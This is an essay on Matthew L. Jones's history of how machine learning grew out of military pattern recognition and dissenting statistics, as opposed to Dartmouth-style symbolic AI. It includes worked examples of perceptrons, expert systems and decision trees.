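# Matthew L. Jones on how machine learning displaced symbolic AI and took its name

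## Jones's argument and the symbolic program that began at Dartmouth, 1955 to the 1980s

Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science at Princeton University who writes about how mathematics, computing machines and large collections of data gained so much authority. He took his doctorate at Harvard, and his earlier books, *The Good Life in the Scientific Revolution* and *Reckoning with Matter*, cover Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz and calculating machines from Pascal to Babbage. He then turned to data and state surveillance; the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a book in progress, *Great Exploitations*, on the surveillance of communications and on information warfare. Jones taught at Columbia University until 2023, when he moved to Princeton. At Columbia in 2017, he and Chris Wiggins, an applied mathematician who is also chief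 data scientist at *The New York Times*, started a course on the history of data. They taught it together for seven years (Bordonaro, *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI*, 2026) and expanded it into a book, *How Data Happened* (2023). Jones had already set out the core of the argument alone in a short 2018 essay.

Present-day artificial intelligence depends on machine learning, in which people fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing its rules. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traced this approach to applied statisticians at odds with their own discipline and to engineers in pattern recognition, the research field that from the 1950s on built machines to sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Military and intelligence agencies paid for much of this work, and decades before Google its algorithms were reading the numbers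 on cheques and picking out tanks in reconnaissance photographs. A familiar history of AI instead runs straight from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers gave the field its name, to today's chatbots. But the Dartmouth group's best-known members went on to build symbolic AI, programs that reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to symbols standing for facts.

Jones wrote the essay about data science, some years before chatbots made AI a common topic, and he treated AI as a field better known and higher in status than data science. He still listed subfields of AI among the sources of the predictive style, alongside applied statistics and database management. It is easy to overstate his claim, which is about how much AI contributed to that style.

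Jones has a practical reason for caring about the proportion. He told Hendrix (2023), in *A History of Data from the Age of Reason*, that looking at the past shows how "things could be otherwise and indeed were otherwise". If machine learning had simply been the next stage of the Dartmouth program, its habits would look natural to any attempt to build intelligence, but they were choices if it came from people with different funders and standards of success.

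### Telling a 1 from a 7

Suppose a bank wants a machine to tell a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 7. A programmer taking the symbolic approach writes rules that report a 7 if one stroke runs across the top and a second descends from its right-hand end, and a 1 if there is a single upright stroke. The rules are easy to read and defend, but then a customer begins each 1 with a long flag, as many Europeans do, and the programmer has to add a clause about the angle of the flag. Another customer crosses their 7s, and a third has a shaky hand that breaks the top stroke in two. A person has to notice each failure and think of a reason for it before repairing the rules.

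The other way starts with digits that people have already labelled. Suppose the program measures only the width in pixels of the ink near the top of each image. Four 1s have widths of 2, 3, 3 and 7 (the last has a flag), and four 7s have widths of 5, 6, 8 and 8. The program tries one cut-off after another, calls anything wider a 7, and counts the mistakes. With a cut-off of 4, it makes one mistake, on the 1 with the flag. With a cut-off of 7, it gets that digit right but two of the 7s wrong. No cut-off does better than 4, so the program keeps 4. Real systems combine hundreds or millions of measurements, but they are built the same way, by adjusting numbers until the errors on the samples fall and then trying the result on fresh digits.

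The second method also uses human knowledge, since a person chose to measure the width at the top and other people supplied the labels. But that knowledge is easier to supply, because the people who label the digits never have to explain how they recognize them.

Instrumentalism, the term in Jones's title, means judging a model by how well it predicts, not by whether it describes the process that produced the data. An instrumentalist is content with the cut-off of 4 as long as it keeps working on new cheques, even though the number explains nothing about handwriting. Someone who wants an explanation will ask how pens, wrists and school copybooks shape the writing. Jones associates the first attitude with "an engineering culture of predictive utility" and the second with "a scientific culture of truth".

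The contrast between rules and data concerns how a program gets its behaviour, while the contrast between truth and prediction concerns what counts as success. Many statisticians fit models to data and also want the models to be true. Jones's 2018 essay is mostly about the dispute between them and people who judge models by their predictions. The dispute with symbolic AI is about rules and data, and it is the subject of chapter 7 of Wiggins and Jones's *How Data Happened*, "Intelligence Without Data".

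### From Turing to the Logic Theorist

In Wiggins and Jones's telling, the symbolic program looks narrow partly because it came after Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. They credit him with a "capacious vision of intelligence" that took in animals as well as people and much besides logic. Some of that breadth fits his wartime work. Codebreaking at Bletchley Park meant finding regularities in huge numbers of intercepted messages, and Jones stressed to Hendrix that it took Turing together with staff and machines able to handle data in bulk. In *How Data Happened*, a 2024 lecture that shares the book's title, Wiggins described two routes to machine intelligence under the heading "Walks at Bletchley Park": learning from experience, and reasoning from facts by rules.

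Both routes appear at the end of Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Course notes from Stanford University describe one as starting with an abstract problem such as chess, and the other as building a machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. Turing, who died in 1954, recommended trying both.

On 31 August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer's work. They were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning and every other feature of intelligence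 precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected that the right group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems by the end of the summer. Hertog reports in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that the foundation provided half of the $14,000 they wanted.

The proposal is the source of the phrase "artificial intelligence". Wiggins quotes McCarthy as saying in 1973 that he invented the term "when we were trying to get money for a summer study". *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, develops the point at more length, describing early AI as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions win support and standing. But McCarthy also gave an intellectual reason. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he recalled in 2006 that he and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and that disappointingly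 few of them had anything to do with making machines behave intelligently. He wanted a name that would "nail the flag to the mast". The two recollections are compatible, since the title of a grant application has to help bring in money and also show colleagues what they are supposed to be working on.

People came to Dartmouth at different times and stayed for different lengths of time, and McCarthy thought the main trouble was that they all kept to their own research agendas. In his account, the stars were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who visited for only a few days. Some months earlier, Simon, a political scientist by training, had told his students that "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." He meant the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, which he and Newell had at that point run only on paper.

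One of the theorems it dealt with is short enough to follow. It holds that if a statement implies its own falsehood, then the statement is false. In symbols, with → for "implies", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the proof runs:

1. (A ∨ A) → A, which is an axiom.
2. (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p, by putting ¬p in place of A.
3. (p → ¬p) → ¬p, because "not p, or q" is the definition of "p implies q", so that ¬p ∨ ¬p can give way to p → ¬p.

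In the step from line 1 to line 2, the rule lets the program replace a letter with any expression, as long as it does so everywhere the letter occurs. This requires only matching and copying strings of symbols, not understanding what p means. The hard part is choosing the replacement. If ten moves are possible at every stage, a five-move proof is one of 100,000 possible sequences, and each additional move multiplies that number by ten. Newell and Simon therefore treated reasoning as a search through a branching tree of possible moves, and gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb for abandoning branches that looked unpromising. The program had all the axioms, permitted moves and heuristics it needed before it started, and nobody trained it on example proofs.

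Simon worked this way because he and Newell held that minds and digital computers were both systems that take in symbols and manipulate them by formal rules. On that view, a program that solves a problem by the steps a person would take is itself a theory of how the person does it. A formula fitted to people's answers might predict them perfectly and still leave the steps unknown. *Allen Newell*, a biographical chapter, quotes Simon's description of Newell's programs as having "exhibited the very intelligence they explained", a position far from instrumentalism. Cox (2023), in *How Data Happened*, an article for Columbia Business School, reports Wiggins's view that Simon consequently wanted researchers to look at "schema", the ways people solve problems, instead of at data, and that he "helped keep the data-driven paradigm down".

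"Without data" fairly describes what went into the Logic Theorist, but it is a little unfair to Simon, who did collect data to test the program. McCarthy recalled that at Dartmouth, Simon and Newell compared its output with protocols, step-by-step records of students working on the same kind of task. The students were told to manipulate strings by the rules and did not need to understand any logic, so their task already resembled the program's.

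Wiggins thinks the whole approach rested on a mistake. In a lecture covered by Northeastern Global News' *What’s the history of artificial intelligence?*, he said that present-day AI does not come from "understanding human intelligence so precisely that we put it into a computer", which is almost a direct denial of the Dartmouth conjecture. The early record partly supports him. The Logic Theorist did startlingly well on textbook theorems, but its successor, the General Problem Solver, disappointed when Newell and Simon applied the same techniques to other situations. According to work by the historian Stephanie Dick cited in Communications of the ACM, later theorem provers far outperformed the Logic Theorist using methods that were not presented as models of human thought. Because these provers were still logic programs, their success is stronger evidence against Simon's psychology than for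 learning from data.

### Expert systems and the supply of rules

By the 1970s some researchers blamed the trouble on the search for general methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, argued in 1977 that a program's problem-solving power came mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He and others used this principle to build expert systems, symbolic programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists in one domain. An early example is DENDRAL, which Aalto University's *AI and Generative Models* dates to 1965. It helped chemists work out a molecule's structure from mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of the molecule's fragments.

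The working parts of an expert system are a store of facts, a store of if-then rules, and a procedure for connecting them. A toy system for diagnosing cars might hold three rules:

- If the starter motor turns slowly and the headlights are dim, the battery is low.
- If the battery is low and the battery is new, the alternator is not charging it.
- If the alternator is not charging the battery and its belt is intact, replace the alternator.

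A mechanic types in that the starter is slow, the headlights are dim, the battery is new and the belt is intact. The program looks for a rule whose conditions all match. Only the first rule's do, so the program adds "the battery is low" to its facts and looks again. Now the second rule matches, and then the third. Programmers call this forward chaining. A system can also chain backward. It starts with the hypothesis "replace the alternator", finds the rule that would establish it, tries to establish that rule's conditions in the same way, and prompts the mechanic for whatever it cannot settle from its other rules. In both cases, the chain of rules also explains the conclusion. A mechanic who doubts the advice can read the three rules in order and point to the one that is wrong, which nobody can do with a cut-off of four pixels.

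This approach required people to supply the rules. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, watched them work and tried to turn what they learned into if-then rules. The process was slow, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In his lecture, Wiggins quotes a source that describes it as the central problem facing knowledge engineering.

Part of the difficulty is that specialists may not be able to explain how they do their work. A bank clerk who has read cheques for twenty years can tell a 1 from a 7 at a glance but may have nothing useful to say about how. If pressed for a rule, the clerk will give one that covers the ordinary cases and forget the exceptions until one turns up. The rest of the difficulty is that rules interfere with one another as they accumulate. A system with 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs that might conflict, and changing one rule can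 alter the outcome of chains of rules that nobody had considered.

The bottleneck in getting knowledge from experts is the best argument the symbolic program produced for machine learning. A clerk labelling digits only has to say what each one is, without explaining the judgment. If there are enough labels and a machine can make use of them, it can learn what experts can't put into words in an interview. Both conditions were hard to meet in the 1970s, so the preference for rules was more reasonable then than it can look now.

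### Neural networks in the Dartmouth proposal

The Dartmouth proposal does not fit a neat opposition between rules at Dartmouth and data elsewhere. Its third agenda item was "Neuron Nets", or how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. McCarthy and colleagues credited several researchers with considerable theoretical and experimental work on the idea. Today, a neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of the connections between its units. The fifth item was machines that improve themselves, and the sixth included methods for forming abstractions "from sensory and other data".

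All four proposers also had some connection with learning machines. Minsky had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve nets and had written his Princeton thesis on the subject. Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology. Shannon's interests included the design of machines that learn. McCarthy had the weakest connection, but even he listed work on how a brain model relates to its environment. The part people remember as a symbolic manifesto is the proposal's second item, which speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. The proposers admitted there that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples.

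Dick goes further, arguing in a 2019 essay, since reposted by Solar Protocol, that standard histories overstate the importance of both the workshop and the symbolic approach associated with it. In her view, AI belongs to much longer histories of what people have counted as intelligence and as artificial, and did not begin at Dartmouth. She also sees divisions within symbolic AI. On her reading, the builders of expert systems had rejected Newell and Simon's premise that intelligence was rule-bound reasoning alone, and had proposed a different theory of what knowledge is. Dick cites Jones's 2018 essay with approval and shares his view that today's AI resembles symbolic AI in little more than name. Her criticism applies less to his account of where machine learning came from than to other people's retellings of it, which tend to cast Dartmouth as the villain.

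The two camps did exist by the 1970s. Communications of the ACM dates their formation to the 1960s, when AI's leaders drew firm boundaries around the field and left out approaches inherited from cybernetics, the postwar study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The leaders were well placed to do this. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven men who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade, and they founded the leading American AI centres at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. Minsky turned against neural networks, his early subject, and co-wrote a book on the limits of the perceptron, a simple neural network. Work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it much less often than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s.

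The opposition between rules and data therefore describes the outcome of the 1960s better than it describes the summer of 1956. McCarthy, who thought the split might be older than the workshop, called it silly to propose that either side should give up and hand over its resources. Jones writes that pattern recognition researchers saw themselves as distant from both symbolic AI and academic statistics but drew heavily on both. Newell, whose side had won, recalled that the AI researchers had ended up in computer science departments, while those who preferred continuous systems such as neural networks had gone to electrical engineering.

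## Pattern recognition outside the AI laboratories, 1950s to 1970s

Newell's remark about electrical engineering departments explains why Jones looked outside the AI laboratories. The people who built machines to sort photographs and read print usually worked elsewhere, in company laboratories and at universities such as Cornell, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Jones therefore pieced their history together from contract reports, prefaces to conference volumes, survey articles and researchers' later recollections. In surveys from the 1960s and early 1970s, these researchers described a group of practitioners with similar goals more than an academic discipline.

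Military funding for pattern recognition usually came with a specific task. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2020) contrasts it with the money that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the leading AI centres with few conditions. A group with open-ended funding can spend years studying how people think, while a contractor has to show that its machine can do the assigned task, such as finding a tank.

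In the early 1960s Philco, newly a division of Ford, had an Army contract to help screen reconnaissance photographs. Laveen Kanal, one of its engineers, described the method in a 1991 foreword that the web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces. Units in a first layer each examined one patch of the photograph and passed a yes or no to further layers, which weighed the answers. The engineers estimated the weights statistically from sample images. The method worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, so Kanal's group could not publish them. The next round of promised funding went to a rival group that worked with optical filters.

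AI teachers often tell a story about an army network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. Philco's project is the closest match, but its engineers processed the images in a way that removed overall brightness before classifying them.

Philco was not the only organization doing this work. Brain, Childress and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute studied aerial photographs for the Army's signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth (*Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*). In *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, Irwin (2024) describes similar work at the CIA. A declassified CIA memorandum, *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, compares two such projects, with their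 names blacked out. The Air Force was paying for one, and the other was about to end because the Navy could no longer afford it.

Jones's other early example, machines that learned to read the numbers on cheques, needs qualifying. According to Mendon-Plasek, commercial reading machines as late as 1968 compared each printed character with a stored template of a known typeface, so they recognized patterns without learning. Jacob Rabinow, who built such machines, wrote that year that nobody had ever asked for one that could program itself, "not even semi-seriously". Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, a volume of reprinted papers, likewise noted that early work on character reading relied on ad hoc techniques and ignored the theory.

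Machines that learned from samples were not yet good enough to sell. John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute, with Army and Navy funding, trained a system on handwritten characters from twelve people and tested it on four others. It got 80 per cent right. If the errors fell at random, only about one thirty-character line in 800 would have no errors. Munson hoped to reach 99 per cent by using the grammar of Fortran, the programming language people were writing in, to correct the mistakes.

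Learning from samples also requires storing them. Jones credits the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, with supporting IBM's development of larger data stores and organizing important early conferences on databases. Companies began accumulating customer records too, starting with airline reservations in the 1960s. Jones points out that such collections can be big because they cover many cases or because they record many variables about each case. Having many variables makes the data high-dimensional, which caused the harder mathematical problems.

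### Training a perceptron on two digits

The best-known learning machine of the period was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) explain in *Perceptron* that Rosenblatt's first design had a 20-by-20 grid of sensors, association units that added up signals from the sensors, and response units that switched on when enough association units were active.

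To tell a 7 from a 1, the bank's machine could now measure the length of the bar across the top of each digit and the amount of ink at the lower right. A sample 7 measures (0.9, 0.2) and a sample 1 measures (0.1, 0.6). The machine multiplies each measurement by an adjustable weight, then adds the results and another adjustable number, the bias. A total above zero means 7, and anything else means 1. Both weights and the bias start at zero.

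The machine changes its weights and bias only when it makes a mistake. If it fails to recognize a 7, it adds that digit's measurements to the weights and 1 to the bias. If it classifies a 1 as a 7, it subtracts the 1's measurements from the weights and 1 from the bias.

| Digit shown | Score | Answer | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 1, wrong | (0.9, 0.2) | 1 |
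| 1 (0.1, 0.6) | 0.09 + 0.12 + 1 = 1.21 | 7, wrong | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 |
| 7 again | 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64 | 7, right | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 |
| 1 again | 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16 | 1, right | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 |

After two corrections, the machine sorts both samples correctly. Nobody wrote a rule for it, but it now uses something like one, counting a long top bar towards a 7 and ink at the lower right against it.

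The next example is a 1 with a long flag, measuring (0.4, 0.7). Its score is 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04, so the machine classifies it as a 7. The correction changes the weights to (0.4, −1.1) and the bias to −1, which makes the machine get the original 7 wrong. One more correction gives weights of (1.3, −0.9) and a bias of 0, which classify all three digits correctly. The corrections are guaranteed to end if some straight line separates the two classes, even though learning one digit can undo another. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* describes this guarantee as remarkable for its time.

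Rosenblatt's aim was scientific and not so far from Simon's; he was not building a cheque reader. Dobson and Mosteirin quote him as saying in 1960 that his group was interested in "duplicating human learning, if it is possible to do so", or at least in understanding how it operates.

Jones thinks that by the late 1960s most pattern recognition researchers no longer cared much whether their networks worked like brains. His evidence is a sentence from Kanal's preface to a 1968 conference volume, in which Kanal attributed whatever success the field had had to the "effective transformation of a perception-recognition problem into a classification problem". Researchers can solve a classification problem by producing the right labels, without the knowledge of how people see that a perception problem requires. If Kanal was right about what had worked, they did not need to imitate the brain.

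This is a fair reading of Kanal but weak support for a claim about "most" researchers. Kanal was an engineer who had worked under an Army contract, and the sentence does not mention brains. At another conference a year later, Satosi Watanabe still listed physiologists and psychologists among the people the field needed. A 1971 paper by the Soviet scientist Alexander Lerner, which Mendon-Plasek quotes for a different purpose, supports the claim better. Lerner wrote that learning was no longer "a mysterious phenomenon inherent to living beings" and now meant minimizing a measure of error.

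The worked example also omits most of the effort, which went into deciding to measure the top bar, finding the digit on the paper, straightening it and cleaning off the specks. Nagy's *State of the art in pattern recognition* (1968), a survey written at IBM, covered this work as well as the mathematics. In a passage that Jones quotes, Nagy admitted that the cost of computing often ruled out applying the standard methods wholesale, and that real problems first needed "somewhat undignified and haphazard manipulation". Even removing specks is risky before the machine has identified the character, because a speck may be part of it. Zobrist's *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* describes the same division between measurements, which reflect what a program's designer feels will be useful, and the fairly systematic methods of classification that follow.

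Jones treats these chores as integral to the field. I think he is right to, given his argument, because researchers in a discipline that values elegant theory will look down on such work, while those in one that values working machines can specialize in it.

### Statisticians who wanted to work with data

Academic statisticians considered them beneath their discipline, at least according to its critics. The best known critic was John Tukey, a mathematician who divided his time between Princeton and Bell Labs. Tukey had worked on what he called "war problems" in the 1940s and came away thinking it natural to use statistics on data. Many others had the same experience, but in Jones's account, the profession's leaders used the money and prestige from the wartime success of applied statistics to build up a theoretical, mathematical subject.

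Tukey's 1962 manifesto, *The Future of Data Analysis*, proposed three changes of attitude. Analysts should seek "scope and usefulness rather than security". They should also accept being wrong moderately often, so that inadequate evidence would more often suggest the right answer, and use mathematics to inform their judgment rather than as proof or a stamp of validity.

The second is the most radical. Tukey wanted exploring data to have the same standing as confirming a hypothesis. Suppose a hospital has records of fifty measurements on each patient. A cautious statistician picks one hypothesis in advance and tests it. An analyst following Tukey looks through all fifty measurements for anything that seems related to recovery and accepts that some leads will be flukes, because a method that never produces false leads will also miss most of the real relationships.

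Similar revolts took place in other countries. In France, Jean-Paul Benzécri founded a school of *analyse des données*, which used computers to explore and describe large tables of data, and predicted that its progress would end up "upsetting all of statistics". In Japan, Hayashi Chikio called his alternative *Deta no Kagaku*, the science of data, and described mathematical statistics as "good-for-nothing and not understandable". Jones gives each of them only a sentence or two, and the Hayashi quotation comes from an interview published in 2004. Still, the parallels suggest that impatience with mathematical statistics did not depend on American defence contracts.

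Tukey and Benzécri fit Jones's title less well. They wanted to see what was in the data rather than predict the next case, and someone can explore data in the hope of finding a true explanation. These statisticians and the engineers had a common opponent and a taste for real data. Their work eventually appeared together in Agrawala's 1977 volume for engineers, which reprints a paper on exploring data that Tukey wrote with Jerome Friedman. The volume also reprints two reports that Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges wrote for the Air Force in the early 1950s. These reports introduced the nearest-neighbour method, in which a program gives a new case the label of the most similar earlier cases, without any theory of what produced the data.

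The clearest statement of the predictive view in Jones's essay comes from Vladimir Vapnik, who worked in the 1960s and 1970s at the Institute for Control Science in Moscow. The institute encouraged computer-based learning from large, high-dimensional data. Looking back in 2006, Vapnik distinguished two ways of drawing general conclusions from examples. In the generative approach, researchers model how the data arise and then use the model to classify. In the predictive approach, they are "just looking for a function that explains the data best".

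The bank's digits show why the number of variables matters. A generative statistician might describe the 7s by one bell-shaped cloud of points and the 1s by another, then ask which cloud a new digit more likely came from. With two measurements, each cloud takes five numbers to describe: two averages, two spreads and one number for how the measurements vary together. But Munson's system recorded each character on a grid of 24 by 24 squares. If each of the 576 squares counts as a measurement, the same description takes 166,752 numbers for every character, and Munson's twelve writers had supplied only 36 samples of each. A dividing line like the perceptron's does not describe the shape of either cloud and takes only 577 numbers, though that is still a lot to estimate from 36 samples of each character.

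Vapnik called the generative approach realist because it requires a model that matches the law of nature behind the data, and the predictive approach instrumentalist because it requires only a function that works. He thought the instrumentalist attitude had "played a crucial role" in the success of pattern recognition. Jones's title therefore uses a word that a leading participant chose for himself. But Vapnik chose it decades later, after his side had won, so his explanation of its success deserves some caution.

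Vapnik later moved to Bell Labs, where in the 1990s he worked with Isabelle Guyon, a French specialist in neural networks, and others on the support vector machine, the method most associated with his name. On the two sample digits, the perceptron stopped as soon as it had no errors, which left the 7 well clear of the dividing line, with a score of 0.64, but the 1 close to it, at −0.16. A support vector machine finds the line that is as far as possible from both. Here it can keep the weights of (0.8, −0.4) and move the bias from 0 to −0.24, which gives scores of 0.40 and −0.40 and makes a slightly odd 1 less likely to land on the wrong side. Jones sees Bell Labs as the place where the American and Soviet strands joined, and where nobody required Vapnik to produce either symbolic AI or a causal model.

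### The border with AI

*Perceptrons*, Minsky's book with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert on the limits of such machines, came out in 1969. The most famous limitation is that a single unit cannot answer yes when exactly one of two features is present and no when both or neither are. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the bias is *c*, the two yes cases require *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* to be above zero, so their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*, must be above zero. The two no cases require *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* to be zero or below, so their sum, which is also *a* + *b* + 2*c*, must be zero or below. No values of *a*, *b* and *c* meet both conditions, so the machine cannot learn the task however long it trains.

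An extra layer of units removes this obstacle. One unit can detect "at least one feature", another can detect "both", and a third can subtract the second answer from the first. But the inner units were hard to train. Kanal recalled that a paper on this by Rosenblatt and two colleagues was "murky indeed" and had no procedure that was guaranteed to converge. Philco had avoided the problem by estimating its weights statistically. Minsky and Papert judged, without proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would probably be sterile.

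People still argue over how much damage the book did. In the usual story, it stopped work on neural networks for more than a decade. Papert later retold this as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, reposted by Daily Papert. The tale has two sister sciences and a rich Lord DARPA (ARPA's later name), and it casts Minsky and Papert as the huntsman whom the jealous sister sends to kill Snow White. It makes research money central to the quarrel. On that view, the proofs seemed final because people in symbolic AI already had the funds and the posts, and were happy to treat a result about one-layer networks as if it applied to networks with more layers. A comment on the LessWrong essay *The perceptron controversy* offers another explanation, that large networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of hardware anyway. It is only a comment, but it agrees with what Nagy wrote about computing costs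 a year before the book came out.

Work on pattern recognition continued into the 1970s. In the survey that opens Agrawala's volume, Kanal counted more than five hundred articles on the subject in English-language engineering journals between 1968 and 1974. For years the closest thing to a textbook had been a single monograph, but by 1974 there were more than half a dozen textbooks. Mendon-Plasek complains that histories of AI use neural networks as a proxy for all of machine learning and therefore find little progress between the late 1950s and the late 1970s. This is the strongest reason to study pattern recognition outside the AI laboratories, as Jones did.

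Pattern recognition and symbolic AI differed in their problems and in what they counted as a solution, but researchers in each field knew well what the other was doing. Newell thought in retrospect that the fields had split by 1955, before the Dartmouth workshop, as Mendon-Plasek (2021) notes in *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning*. The term "machine learning" is also older than "artificial intelligence". Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers in London, used it in a 1953 textbook. But Newell and Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, an early leader in pattern recognition, spoke in the same 1955 conference session on learning machines, Newell about chess and Selfridge about reading letters. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that the two communities kept attending many of the same meetings and reading each other's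 papers. Their funders also overlapped, since ARPA paid for a system at the RAND Corporation that recognized characters people drew with a light pen.

Mendon-Plasek is mainly interested in what the early researchers thought learning was for. Selfridge and his colleague Gerald Dinneen wrote a program to tell printed As from Os without giving it an ideal A to compare with. They thought that As need have nothing in common except that people treat them as the same letter, and that a machine could learn to do the same only from examples. Selfridge wrote that "experience alone affects the kind of thing we regard as significant". The same round mark, for example, may be the letter O in one place and a zero in another.

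A machine's answers therefore depend on the examples it happened to see. Mendon-Plasek argues that these researchers defended this subjectivity as a virtue. A bank's machine trained on cheques from one city will learn how people there write 7s. This is a defect if there is a true 7 to find, but Selfridge did not think there was. Donald MacKay, a British physicist, went further in 1951 and argued that a machine's prejudices were the source of its originality. Two machines, like two people, might draw different conclusions from the same data and both be useful.

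This account extends Jones's history backwards in time and across to Britain, and it explains why anyone wanted learning machines when templates read cheques perfectly well. It draws on Mendon-Plasek's dissertation, *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-95* (2022), which Jones advised, so it is not independent confirmation. But Mendon-Plasek disagrees with Jones on the important point of what researchers wanted. Jones describes researchers who sought accurate predictions, while those in Mendon-Plasek's account wanted machines that could cope with what nobody could have predicted, and collected more data for that reason. Before the 1980s, Mendon-Plasek writes, they rarely justified learning programs by the percentage of labels the programs got right, because they knew that figures from different data sets could not be compared. Munson, who reported 80 per cent, said much the same about such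 figures.

Part of the disagreement comes from which writers are being compared. MacKay and the Booths were writing in the early 1950s and soon moved on to other work, while Kanal and Nagy were writing in 1968, after a decade of contracts. Accuracy may have become more important as sponsors asked for results. A count of correct labels was also never quite a neutral standard. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, pointed out that a machine that misreads a 4 as an asterisk has made a less serious mistake than one that misreads it as a 9. Chow proposed giving each kind of error its own penalty and having the machine minimize the total, so someone first had to decide how serious each mistake was.

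## How prediction came to outrank explanation, 1970s to 2009

Most researchers came to judge a learning program by the share of new cases it got wrong, a simpler score than Chow's graded penalties, and many came to care about that score more than about understanding the result. In *Decision Trees, Random Forests, and the Genealogy of the Black Box* (2023), Jones writes that historians must "explain, rather than take as given" this shift towards prediction. Ames and Mazzotti (2023) present the chapter, in the volume that contains it, *Algorithmic Modernity*, as a reply to the common story that huge data sets, faster computers and new techniques explain the whole boom in machine learning.

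Jones's main example is the decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees were among the easiest learning methods for people to understand in the 1980s, but by about 2000 researchers were combining them into some of the hardest models to interpret.

### Ozone, ships and chlorine

Leo Breiman, the statistician central to this history, gave up a university post in probability theory and worked for thirteen years as a freelance consultant before joining Berkeley in 1980. He predicted air pollution in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and identified ships from radar returns for what he called "spook agencies".

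Breiman (2001) recalled in *Statistical Modeling* that the pollution project failed. Officials issued ozone alerts in the morning and wanted to issue them twelve hours sooner. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted equations to the first five years, discarding variables along the way, and tested the equations on the last two. They produced too many false alarms.

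Discarding variables was standard practice, and William Meisel's 1972 textbook advised readers to keep the number of features small. In a 1977 report for the Air Force that Jones quotes, Breiman and his colleague Meisel complained that the usual pattern recognition methods "give a one gulp answer", which forces the analyst to shrink high-dimensional data drastically beforehand. Suppose wind speed affects ozone only on hot days. Over a whole year the connection looks weak, so the analyst drops wind speed, and later steps can't use it.

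A second project for the agency went better. Breiman had to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. DENDRAL had used rules to interpret the same kind of data. Spectra vary in length, but standard statistical methods expect the same measurements for every case. Breiman therefore studied the hallmarks of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions that could be asked of any spectrum. The program then used 25,000 known compounds to choose which questions to use and in what order. On 5,000 other compounds, it was right 95 per cent of the time, both for those with chlorine and for those without. People still supplied a great deal of chemistry, as they had for DENDRAL, but they no longer had to work out how to combine it.

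### How a tree picks a question

Suppose a program has records of ten days, five followed by high ozone and five by low. It measures how mixed a group of days is by the Gini impurity, the chance that two days drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, belong to different classes. If *p* is the share of high-ozone days, the impurity is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)². For all ten days, it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50.

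The program now tries different questions. "Was it above 30 degrees at noon?" divides the days into a hot group with four high and one low, and a cool group with one high and four low. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the average falls from 0.50 to 0.32. A question about humidity that produces groups of 3–2 and 2–3 lowers it only to 0.48. The program therefore keeps the temperature question and repeats the search inside each group. It may find that a question about wind speed works best for hot days but is useless for cool ones. A tree can therefore use a variable that a method that analyzed all the days at once would have missed.

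A program that keeps splitting until every group contains only one outcome will classify all ten days correctly, but it will probably have fitted some coincidences in the data. Analysts therefore prune the tree and test it on new cases.

People with no statistical training can follow a decision tree. In the late 1970s Breiman built one to find out why criminal trials in Colorado took so long, and explained it to the state's judges. One of its branches was for a district where trials were slow. On the way out he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

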